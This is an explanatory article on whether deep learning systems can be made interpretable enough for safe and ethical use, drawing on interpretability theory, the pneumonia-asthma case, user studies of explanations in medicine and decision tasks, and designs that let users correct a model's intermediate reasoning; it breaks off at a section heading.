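# Can deep learning systems be made interpretable enough for safe and ethical use?

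## What does it mean to say that a deep learning system can be made interpretable?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses artificial neural networks. It underlies most current systems for translating text, recognising images and answering questions in conversation. Developers choose a network's structure, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network to fit data. Because no one writes the rules the system follows, even its developers often cannot explain how it reaches a particular answer. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a trained network, called a model, arrives at its outputs.

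The demand for interpretability is practical. In its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology lists credit scoring, medical diagnosis, hiring and driving among the areas where machine learning systems now act with less and less supervision. It concludes that systems in high-stakes settings must be interpretable by their human operators. Researchers disagree about whether people can understand every deep learning system that well. Much of the dispute arises because they use "interpretable" to mean quite different things.

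### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation. Its input, such as the pixels of an image, is a list of numbers. A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing any negative result with zero. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer gives the output. The weights are the network's parameters, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. The numbers computed along the way are its activations, which depend on the input. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers.

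Training sets the parameters, usually starting from random values. A program runs the network on examples and measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works out, for each parameter, whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have reduced the error, and shifts each one a little in that direction. The program repeats these steps many thousands of times, a procedure called gradient descent.

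A network with only ten parameters illustrates all of this. It belongs to *AlgZoo*, a collection of small models that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026. Its task is to take two numbers, a and b, and give the position of the second largest, which is the smaller one. ARC's researchers also set the ten weights by hand to make a version that never errs, and its arithmetic is short. Two neurons, p and q, start at zero. When a arrives, p becomes the larger of a and zero, and q becomes the larger of −a and zero, so p − q equals a. When b arrives, p becomes the larger of b − a and zero, and q becomes the larger of a − b and zero. The score for the first position is p − q, which is now b − a, and the score for the second position is a − b. The network picks the position with the higher score. Given 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so it picks the first position, where the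 3 is.

The ten numbers can thus be summarized by saying that the network subtracts and checks the sign. The version that gradient descent produced has the same pattern of plus and minus signs but less tidy values, and it gives the wrong answer for about one in 13,000 pairs. ARC's researchers derived that error rate from the weights, without counting mistakes.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes the tokens of a text in parallel, whereas the ten-parameter network takes its inputs one after another. In each layer of a transformer, a mechanism called attention computes how much the activations at one token should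 draw on those at others. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the model from the system around it, which chooses the tokens and may also call tools or combine several models. An explanation of the network alone may therefore leave some of the system's behaviour unexplained.

### Why full access is not yet understanding

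Anyone who has a neural network's parameters can run it on any input, read every activation, change any of them and observe the effect, so it seems odd at first that people often call neural networks black boxes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this access to that of a physicist who could see and move every atom at will.

Deep learning systems are hard to interpret partly because they are so large. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) report that ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and uses about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. A person doing one operation per second without a break would need over 300 years to finish the calculation, and would probably still not know why the network chose a label such as "cat".

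Size is not the only difficulty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three levels that David Marr proposed in 1982 for describing any information-processing machine: the goal of the computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. Researchers know a neural network's implementation exactly, since it consists of multiplications with known weights. They mostly don't know the algorithm, because no human designed it. The quantities that matter to the algorithm need not correspond to single neurons or parameters, so researchers have to propose candidates and test them, much as physicists did with particles they could not see.

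ARC's models show that even very small networks can be hard to understand fully. Its researchers believe that they more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters. Despite substantial work, they have not fully understood one with 432 parameters, which finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They have worked out parts of it, such as a neuron that approximately holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. In the comment *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, a reader fitted the activations of four neurons well with a simple formula, but acknowledged that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

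### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

In his influential paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the term. He divided existing notions of interpretability into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a trained model without necessarily showing its mechanism.

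Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to its training. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The hand-set network above is simulatable. Lipton points out that this depends more on a model's size than on its type. A very deep decision tree is not simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to step through. A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for patients whose blood pressure exceeds some value. These meanings can be fragile. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency. *Algorithmic transparency* means understanding the training procedure, for example having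 a proof that it will settle on a unique solution. Linear models have such proofs, but Lipton found that modern deep learning did not. He added that humans have none of these kinds of transparency.

Post-hoc explanations are given after a decision is made, as when people explain their choices to each other. For a network, a saliency map can highlight the parts of an input where a change would most affect the output. A second model can produce a justification in words, or a program can retrieve the training examples that the network represents most similarly to the input. These methods are attractive because they leave the original model and its accuracy unchanged, but their explanations may have little to do with how the model reached its decision. Lipton cites admissions officials who attributed decisions to applicants' "leadership" when this often disguised racial or gender discrimination,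 and he warns that developers could, deliberately or not, optimise a system to produce similarly misleading explanations.

Developers can also make a model interpretable by design, building it so that a person can read some or all of the steps that lead to an output. Gilpin and colleagues treat building such models as separate from explaining a finished network.

### Readable, complete and faithful explanations

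An explanation can be easy to follow and still be little help in predicting what the model will do next. Gilpin and colleagues therefore judge explanations by both interpretability and completeness. They call an explanation interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to understand and uses terms that mean something to that person. An explanation is more complete if it lets people predict the model's behavior in more situations. Printing all the parameters and operations of any neural network gives a perfectly complete explanation, but nobody can understand it.

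Real methods fall between the two extremes. DeepRED converts a network into a decision tree that follows the original closely, but the tree can be very large. LIME varies a single input slightly, records how the output changes and fits a small linear formula to the results. The formula is readable but holds only near that input. Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to assess a method across the whole range between the extremes. They also call it fundamentally unethical to win users' trust with a simplified description whose limits those users cannot understand.

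Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They suggest that when an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind.

An explanation can predict a network's outputs correctly and still be wrong about how the network computes them. Suppose someone claims that the hand-set network compares its two numbers digit by digit. That account predicts every output, so it has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. It lacks explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps to match too, because the activations show that the network subtracts one number from the other. With two neurons, anyone can check this. With billions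 of parameters, the activations are just as visible, but it is much harder to establish which description of them is right. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem, because the tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. At a minimum, a useful test must be one that an explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a method is not explaining the model if it gives the same explanation after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers.

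### The claim and its readings

The claim at issue is that people can understand any deep learning system well enough to use it safely and ethically. Several well-known statements are similar but weaker. Gehrmann (2020), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Natural Language Generation with Interpretable Neural Networks*, considers a physician who receives a prediction without reasons and should not trust it blindly. He concludes that interpretability is "a crucial goal for the safe and ethical application of all deep learning systems", but he does not claim that the goal can be reached. CSET's "must" likewise expresses a need without asserting that it can be met.

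Gehrmann is also cautious in his closing chapter, on the ethics of programs that generate text. He observes that as language models grew larger, they wrote more natural text but became less interpretable, and he argues that architectures with built-in interpretability could address this trade-off and perhaps avoid it. He proposes that a text-generating system should do no harm, treat people fairly and without bias, and let a person overrule its output. He says every model of the time violated the first two principles, which is why he added the third. His case therefore depends on human control as much as on understanding, and he holds that a model's design limits both.

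Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closer to asserting that understanding is attainable. Their "Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, within some class of complexity. The weak version is that humans can understand most of it. It would count against both versions if networks depended heavily on "alien concepts", which are ideas that matter to the computation but that no person could grasp even with good explanations. They offer the principle as a conjecture, give no arguments for its truth, and leave others to define the class of complexity. Until someone does, it is hard to see how the principle could be tested.

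The meaning of the claim depends heavily on how strong an understanding is required. Complete understanding means a readable account that correctly predicts what a model does on every input. ARC uses a different standard for "full understanding", which concerns a model's overall accuracy. Its researchers count, in bits, how many surprising facts an explanation has to assume, and check whether the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. For the trained ten-parameter network, they counted about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for two near-exact coincidences. They judged this a plausible match for the amount of optimisation. They checked every case individually, and the number of cases grows exponentially with depth, so the method does not carry over to much deeper networks.

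Sufficient understanding means knowing enough about a model to decide whether to use it for a particular purpose. Lipton describes a model, studied by Caruana and colleagues, that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The data supported this because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away. To reject the model for this purpose, the hospital needs to know how it handles asthma, even if much else about the model remains unknown. The hospital also needs to know to ask about asthma, which is often harder than finding the answer.

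Partial understanding is true information about some of a model's workings, but it may not cover what matters. The findings about single neurons in ARC's 432-parameter network are an example.

*Audience* matters as well. Gehrmann distinguishes architects, who design new kinds of network and know their internals, from trainers, who apply known designs to a field, and from end users such as clinicians or bankers, who know their own subject but may know nothing about the model. A list of influential phrases in a patient's record may satisfy a clinician who already agrees with the prediction but not help one who disagrees. His scheme omits regulators and the people a system makes decisions about. Lipton, discussing European rules that were then new, argued that a useful explanation for people affected by a decision must rest on falsifiable claims and offer a way to change the decision if those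 claims are false. An architect's diagram of circuits would not give them a way to change the decision.

The claim that all deep learning systems can be made interpretable is ambiguous in *scope*. It may mean that people can explain every existing network, or that for every task someone could build an understandable network instead. ARC's researchers could not fully explain the 432-parameter network, but they built a larger one by hand that they understood and that reached 99% accuracy on the same task. This supports the second reading for one very simple task, but it doesn't explain the original network.

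| Reading | What would decide it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Complete understanding of all systems | One network with no readable account that holds on every input | Easy to refute |
| Complete understanding of some systems | One tiny network that people can follow in full | Easy to satisfy |
| Sufficient understanding of all systems | An answer to the deciding question for every system and use | Hard to prove or refute |
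| Sufficient understanding of some systems | One decision that turned on the right piece of knowledge | Fairly easy to satisfy |
| Partial understanding of all systems | Any true finding about the workings of each system | Easy to satisfy |

A simple counterexample refutes the strongest reading, even without the formal proofs against it. Developers can train a network to memorise a huge table of random answers. Because the table has no pattern, any correct account of the network must be about as long as the table, which is too long for anyone to understand. The counterexample does little to weaken the case for interpretability, since nobody has a reason to deploy such a network.

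The reading that people disagree about is that all deep learning systems can be understood well enough. No one can check this claim until its defenders say what decision the understanding is for and who makes it. A doctor deciding whether to overrule one prediction needs a very different amount of knowledge about a network than a regulator deciding whether to approve the same network for every hospital in a country.

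## Does safe and ethical use require interpretability, and do explanations help the people who receive them?

People who want to require that models be interpretable before they are used often argue that an explanation can expose errors that tests miss. Their standard example is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. How much this case proves depends on its details.

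### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. On one of the project's datasets, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each patient characteristic. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

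Another method in the project produced readable rules, including the one about asthma. In a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the researchers showed this rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. The care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The records therefore showed the risk of death for people with asthma after intensive treatment, but the hospitals wanted to know the risk of sending such a patient home.

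Ordinary testing could not have revealed the problem. Developers test a model on patients whose records they did not use to train it, but here those patients had received the same intensive care. Predicting low risk for them was therefore accurate and raised the model's test score.

The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to try on real patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The project instead used logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

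Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients with 46 characteristics each. They trained a model that draws a separate risk curve for each characteristic, adds the results, and includes a few terms for pairs of characteristics. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.846 of a random forest, which is much harder to read. The asthma pattern reappeared. The curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not recognised. The researchers suspected the same cause and recommended further investigation. These findings seem to justify the earlier worry about unnoticed patterns.

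The case is weaker evidence for explaining neural networks than people often assume. The researchers inferred that the 1990s networks must have learned the asthma pattern because a less accurate method had found it in the same data, but nobody looked inside the networks. They also needed doctors who knew how hospitals treated asthmatic patients to explain where the rule came from. The case does show that a readable model can reveal a fault in the data that a good test score hides.

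*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a more recent example from deep learning, work by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee on networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The networks were highly accurate, but many relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. These features can correlate with the disease in one collection of X-rays but not in another.

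### Contesting a decision and answering for it

Finding errors is mainly a job for developers and the institutions that buy their models, but a person refused a loan wants to be able to contest the decision. If the bank tells her that it counted an outstanding debt, she can show that she has repaid it, whereas a score alone gives her nothing specific to dispute. Lipton's requirement that explanations rest on falsifiable claims serves this purpose, and some laws now require explanations. A model that is right about 99 applicants in 100 may still be wrong about her, so a high accuracy rate doesn't answer her complaint.

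Patients may weigh the risks and side effects of different treatments differently from their doctors or the model's designers. Grote takes seriously the worry that opaque models bring back paternalism by making it harder for patients to share in the decision. But he doubts that showing patients an explanation of each prediction is the remedy, since reading charts and statistical summaries would burden them. He would prefer that patients learn how the model works in general from clinicians or consent forms.

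A third argument concerns responsibility. A hospital may let a model advise while a clinician makes the final decision and is responsible for it. According to Grote, a clinician who bases a treatment on a prediction without knowing the factors behind it may fail in due diligence. The clinician also can't tell when to overrule the model without knowing whether those factors fit medical knowledge. This would weaken Gehrmann's safeguard that a person should always be able to overrule the output.

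The argument from responsibility depends on explanations making clinicians better at telling when the model is wrong, which researchers can test. The argument from contestability does not depend on improved accuracy, because the applicant benefits from knowing about the debt even if the explanation doesn't make the loan officer more accurate.

### Trusting what has been shown to work

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should treat machine learning as it has long treated treatments that nobody can fully explain. As Grote summarises his argument, medicine often develops powerful treatments before anyone understands how they work, and explanations based on such incomplete knowledge are often misleading. Doctors therefore rely on randomised trials. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average in age, severity of illness and everything else,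 so a difference in their outcomes is good evidence that the treatment works, whatever the mechanism. In London's view, requiring an explanation as well would hold models to a stricter standard than drugs. He wants hospitals to judge a model by the same kind of evidence, preferably from a trial that measures what happens to patients as well as how often the predictions are correct.

The same question applies to medical equipment. Grote notes that most clinicians could not explain how ultrasound or a CT scanner works, and that the US Food and Drug Administration classes machine learning models as medical devices, in a similar category to ultrasound and X-ray machines.

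Grote groups Krishnan's "Against Interpretability" (2020) with works that treat opacity as a problem only when it obstructs some purpose. On this view, anyone who demands interpretability has to say what it is for, and the demand loses its force if something else would serve that purpose. For instance, a regulator who suspects that a bank's model discriminates can compare its error rates for different groups without looking inside it. That comparison would not help an applicant the bank refused, who needs to know about her own case. Still, the view is right that people who demand interpretability should say what they would do with it.

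Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a related position, computational reliabilism. They hold that a clinician can be justified in trusting a model if it is backed by a reliable process. Grote lists four signs of such a process: developers have verified and validated the model, they have checked that its results are robust, the model has a record of successful and unsuccessful use, and experts have contributed their knowledge. Durán and Jongsma allow that transparency could be a further safeguard, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

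### When a good record does not carry over

Grote's main reply is that a model's record may not carry over to new conditions. Researchers commonly claim that a drug's effect will carry over from a trial to ordinary practice if the trial included the relevant groups of patients. But a model that worked in one hospital may fail in another in the same city because the second hospital labels its data differently, serves different patients or uses another camera. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. Grote cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during its development. When a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting produced many images that the model could not grade.

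He also objects that even a good average doesn't show whether a model is right about a particular patient, and that London's approach leaves clinicians with little to do but defer to the model. He argues that Durán and Jongsma's conditions are too vague to apply. Their formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, so a slightly better successor to a bad model would qualify as reliable.

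The pneumonia case shows another limit of relying on trials. A randomised trial would have exposed the asthma problem, as a defender of London's view could point out, because it would have measured deaths among patients whom the model sent home. But some of those patients might have died to provide the evidence. If asthmatic patients were a small minority, a benefit to everyone else could also have hidden the harm in the average. The 1990s project intended to run a clinical trial, but its researchers excluded the neural networks because they did not know what the networks had learned. They needed some understanding of the models before they could decide whether a trial was ethical.

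Interpretability doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand distribution shift either. Grote says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new conditions. Developers could in principle do without it by training on data so large and varied that the model almost never encounters anything new, though privacy rules and the small size of medical datasets make this difficult. Even an inspector who can see every factor may not know which ones to worry about. Many diseases have no known biological markers, so nobody can tell whether a pattern reflects the disease or an accident of the data.

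These arguments support requiring interpretability only in some circumstances. A good track record can be enough when developers can test a model under the conditions of its use and early failures would do little damage. Someone, though not necessarily the person who receives the predictions, needs to know what the model relies on when the data reflect decisions that the model will change, when conditions are likely to shift, or when discovering its failures through use would put people at serious risk.

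### Can people use a clear model to catch its mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the assumption behind the argument from responsibility with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a simple model. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features of an apartment or eight. The researchers chose apartments for which all versions gave the same prediction (with one exception, described below), so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

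The two-feature formula for apartment prices was about as interpretable as a model can be. It added about $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom to a constant. People who saw it were much better at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature version as a black box. Their own adjustments made the estimates worse on average.

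The researchers then showed participants apartments that the model overpriced because it ignored the balance between bathrooms and bedrooms. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula, and so the reason for the mistake, stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. For another with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two- and eight-feature models gave different predictions, both too high. The two groups strayed from the predictions by similar amounts, but estimates of the real price were again worse among those who saw the formula. The researchers ran three more experiments to find the reason.

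| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of showing the formula on correcting large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical US levels | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Harmful without the warning, no significant difference with it |

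The results fit a suggestion by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that the formula gave people more to look at, so they overlooked how odd the apartment was. The explanation was the model itself, so a lack of faithfulness can't be the problem. The experiments are limited, because the participants were laypeople who received a fixed payment regardless of performance, and all of them worked on one kind of task with a linear model. A property valuer might have noticed three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment immediately.

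### Do explanations make human–AI teams more accurate?

Earlier studies had often found that people made better decisions when a model explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the studies it compared, the model alone did better than the person and the model together. In one, people who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, but the model alone reached 87.0%. An explanation could therefore raise accuracy by persuading people to agree with the model more often, without helping them recognise its errors.

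Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the model's accuracy to an average person's, so that the person and the model could correct each other. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, and after screening, each condition had about 100 people. In two of the tasks, people judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, and a bonus for high accuracy gave people a reason not to copy it.

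Some participants saw the model's answer with a confidence score, its estimate of how likely it was to be right. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was a set of words or phrases highlighted by LIME or a human expert, and for logic questions it was a short written argument. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the model's answer and confidence score, accuracy was 89%, higher than people or the model achieved alone. Adding highlights for the predicted answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

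The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people were about 5% more accurate with the explanation when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of those mistakes obvious and then learned to rely on the model less.

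They also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but doubting the model only helps someone who can then find the right answer, and final accuracy did not improve significantly.

The experiment is better evidence about persuasive explanations than about faithful ones. One of the researchers wrote the arguments for the logic questions, including plausible arguments for wrong answers. These arguments did not describe how the model chose its answer, and LIME's highlights only approximate what a model does. Still, together with the apartment experiments, the results suggest that people can misuse an explanation whether or not it is faithful.

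### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals might do better than people recruited online. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two of the cases came without AI, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own (Physician's Weekly, 2023).

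The researchers deliberately biased some of the models that made the predictions. Patient Safety Learning (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% over their baseline when they saw a normal model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3% when they saw a biased model's predictions, and explanations did not reverse the drop.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information on which the biased models relied, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had the training to know that bone density does not diagnose pneumonia, but the explanations still did not restore their accuracy. One reason may be that the explanations were images. Grote complains that image highlights show clinicians "where to look but not what to see". A clinician who sees a coloured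 patch over part of an X-ray has to work out that the model is using bone density. The clinicians were also answering a survey about written cases, and they might have looked harder at a real patient.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. In the 13 studies that measured whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI, explanations helped in five, had no effect in six and made performance worse in two. The review counted results rather than pooling them, so the six may include studies that were too small to detect a real benefit. Other outcomes were also mixed. Explanations led clinicians to accept more correct advice in two studies and lowered their trust in wrong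 advice in two others. In three studies, however, clinicians with explanations did worse when the AI was wrong.

Many studies of explanations are also open to bias. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rates only eight (15.7%) of the studies it covers as having a low risk of bias. One of those eight separated the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with both predictions and highlighted regions. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% when the highlighted regions were added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. If the study had compared only the first and last conditions, the whole gain of six percentage points would have seemed to come from explainable AI, although most of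 it came from the predictions alone.

The most encouraging result comes from skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with a model's predictions and 82.7% when they also received explanations. This is the right comparison for judging explanations, and the difference was significant. But while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. A hospital introducing the system would want to know in advance which dermatologists were likely to get worse.

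Explanations can also help laypeople. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) studied how people understand radiology reports. On some tasks, both the participants and the AI were initially wrong, and participants moved towards the correct answer after seeing an explanation of the AI's mistake. Explanations can therefore do more than encourage people to defer to the AI.

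Positive results are less reassuring when a study leaves out cases where the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, as its authors acknowledge. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have improved their accuracy, and the study could not have detected harmful deference to wrong advice. Many evaluations don't test how explanations affect users at all. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) examined 20 studies and found none that tested whether clinicians understood an explanation or whether it changed their decisions.

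Most of this evidence also comes from artificial settings and from models that classify images or records. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical practice, 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled, and three used large language models. Three studies are too few to tell whether a chatbot's ability to argue for its answer and respond to follow-up questions makes it better at helping clinicians find its mistakes or at talking them out of their doubts.

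### What an explanation demands of the person who reads it

The experiments show that the difficulty of interpretability depends partly on the reader, although researchers often describe it as a fact about the model, such as its size. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, observes that calling a model simulatable doesn't specify how much effort a user needs to work out a prediction. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent around 17 seconds on a review and a minute on a logic question. A clinician with a full ward may have little more time for each alert, and Grote warns that extra explanations can add to the mental load that causes errors. Even a faithful explanation will go unread in that setting if it takes ten minutes to check.

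How much an explanation helps also depends on the user's skill. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice, which suggests that knowing the subject protects people. But even experts don't always know what to make of an explanation. When a model highlights something that a radiologist would ignore, the highlight may be an error, or it may mark a sign of disease that medicine doesn't yet know. The better the model is compared with its user, the harder this is to judge, because most disagreements will then be the user's mistake.

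Better explanations may not stop people from deferring to a model, and the measures that worked in these experiments were often simpler. Warning people that an apartment was unusual removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula, and the disadvantage was also absent when people wrote down their own estimate first. In Bansal and colleagues' study, a confidence score helped participants as much as an explanation did. Designers of decision aids could try these measures even with a model that nobody understands, but a warning system would have to recognise unusual cases, and a confidence score is useful only if it tracks how often the model is right.

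Interpretability is still useful, but we should expect the people who examine a model before its release to use it, rather than the model's users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had read their model's formula, so they knew it would overprice an apartment with three bathrooms, and they used that knowledge to design the test that their participants failed. The pneumonia researchers also had time to study a suspicious rule and doctors to ask about it. Examiners can search for faults over weeks, whereas users see one case at a time and usually have no reason to suspect a fault. The evidence for this division of labour is a few well-documented cases, and a controlled comparison of inspectors with and without explanations would make it stronger.

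A faithful explanation that gives a developer sufficient understanding of a model may not do the same for the clinician who uses it. A hospital that holds clinicians responsible for catching the model's errors should first check that they can do so. If they can't, giving them an explanation mostly makes it easier to blame them afterwards.

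## How far does a model's design limit what people can do with it?

A clinician who sees that a model has misread an X-ray can ignore its answer, but will find it harder to correct the misreading and have the model work out a new answer, because most neural networks have no place to enter the correction. Some researchers argue that users can correct a network's reasoning only in the ways its developers allowed for when they designed it.

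In the introduction to his dissertation, Gehrmann calls interpretability a crucial goal and writes that three case studies show it to be "an attainable goal for the safe and ethical application of all deep learning systems". In one study, clinicians rated explanations from a program that identified medical conditions in patients' records. The other two presented a tool for finding the patterns a network has learned and a debugger for translation models. Three language-processing tools are weak evidence for a claim about all deep learning systems. Gehrmann immediately qualifies the claim, adding that in these cases people could interact with the model only as its design permitted.

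### Watching a model and correcting it

Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019) had already based a design method on this restriction in *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*. In what they call "collaborative semantic inference", a person and a model produce one output together, and the person can change the model's intermediate decisions as well as its final answer. They sort existing tools into three levels by how much each lets a person do.

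In *passive observation*, the person looks at a fixed display, such as a heatmap over an image or a chart of how training is going. *Interactive observation* lets the person change something and watch the result. A developer using the debugger for translation models, for example, can alter the input sentence or constrain the translation to find out which part of the model caused an error. In *interactive collaboration*, the person's feedback changes the model itself or its reasoning about the case at hand. People could already change models by labelling examples for further training, but Gehrmann and colleagues surveyed existing tools and found hardly any that let an end user change the reasoning behind a single decision.

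Anyone can observe a network, even one that was never designed to be observed. But Gehrmann and colleagues argue that to correct its reasoning, users need a hook, an intermediate variable built into the model that they can read and set. The hook has to make sense to non-experts and match how they already think about the task. For example, Turkish pronouns do not show gender, so translating them into English often requires choosing one. By treating gender as a hook, Google Translate could show both versions and let the user choose.

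### What a hook adds to the calculation

A model with a hook computes the probability of an output in two stages:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x,z) p(z|x)

Here x is the input, y is a possible output and z is the hook. One network estimates p(z|x), the probability of each value of the hook given the input. Another estimates p(y|x,z), the probability of the output given the input and that value of the hook. Σ_z means adding up the product of these two probabilities over every possible value of z.

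Suppose a model is summarising an article about water on Mars. The hook is A if the next sentence should draw on a passage about an ancient ocean, and B if it should draw on a passage about polar ice. The output y is "ocean" as the next word. The model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. The word "ocean" has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B, so its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

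An editor who wants the passage about ice can set z to B. This overrides the model's probabilities for A and B, and the probability of "ocean" falls to 0.2. If the model has already written "ocean", she can also estimate which passage it used. Dividing the 0.63 that came through A by the total of 0.69 gives A a probability of about 0.91, up from 0.7.

A network without a hook could also give "ocean" a probability of 0.69, but the editor could not tell from that number what a correction would do. If A had a probability of 0.5 and "ocean" had a probability of 0.48 under B, the total would still be 0.69. Setting z to B would then give "ocean" a probability of 0.48 instead of 0.2.

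The formula works equally well if the value labelled A has little to do with the ancient ocean, but the editor's correction will then do something she did not intend. The second network also still receives the whole input x, so it can use information that the hook was supposed to control. Both problems occur in working systems.

### A summariser with one hook

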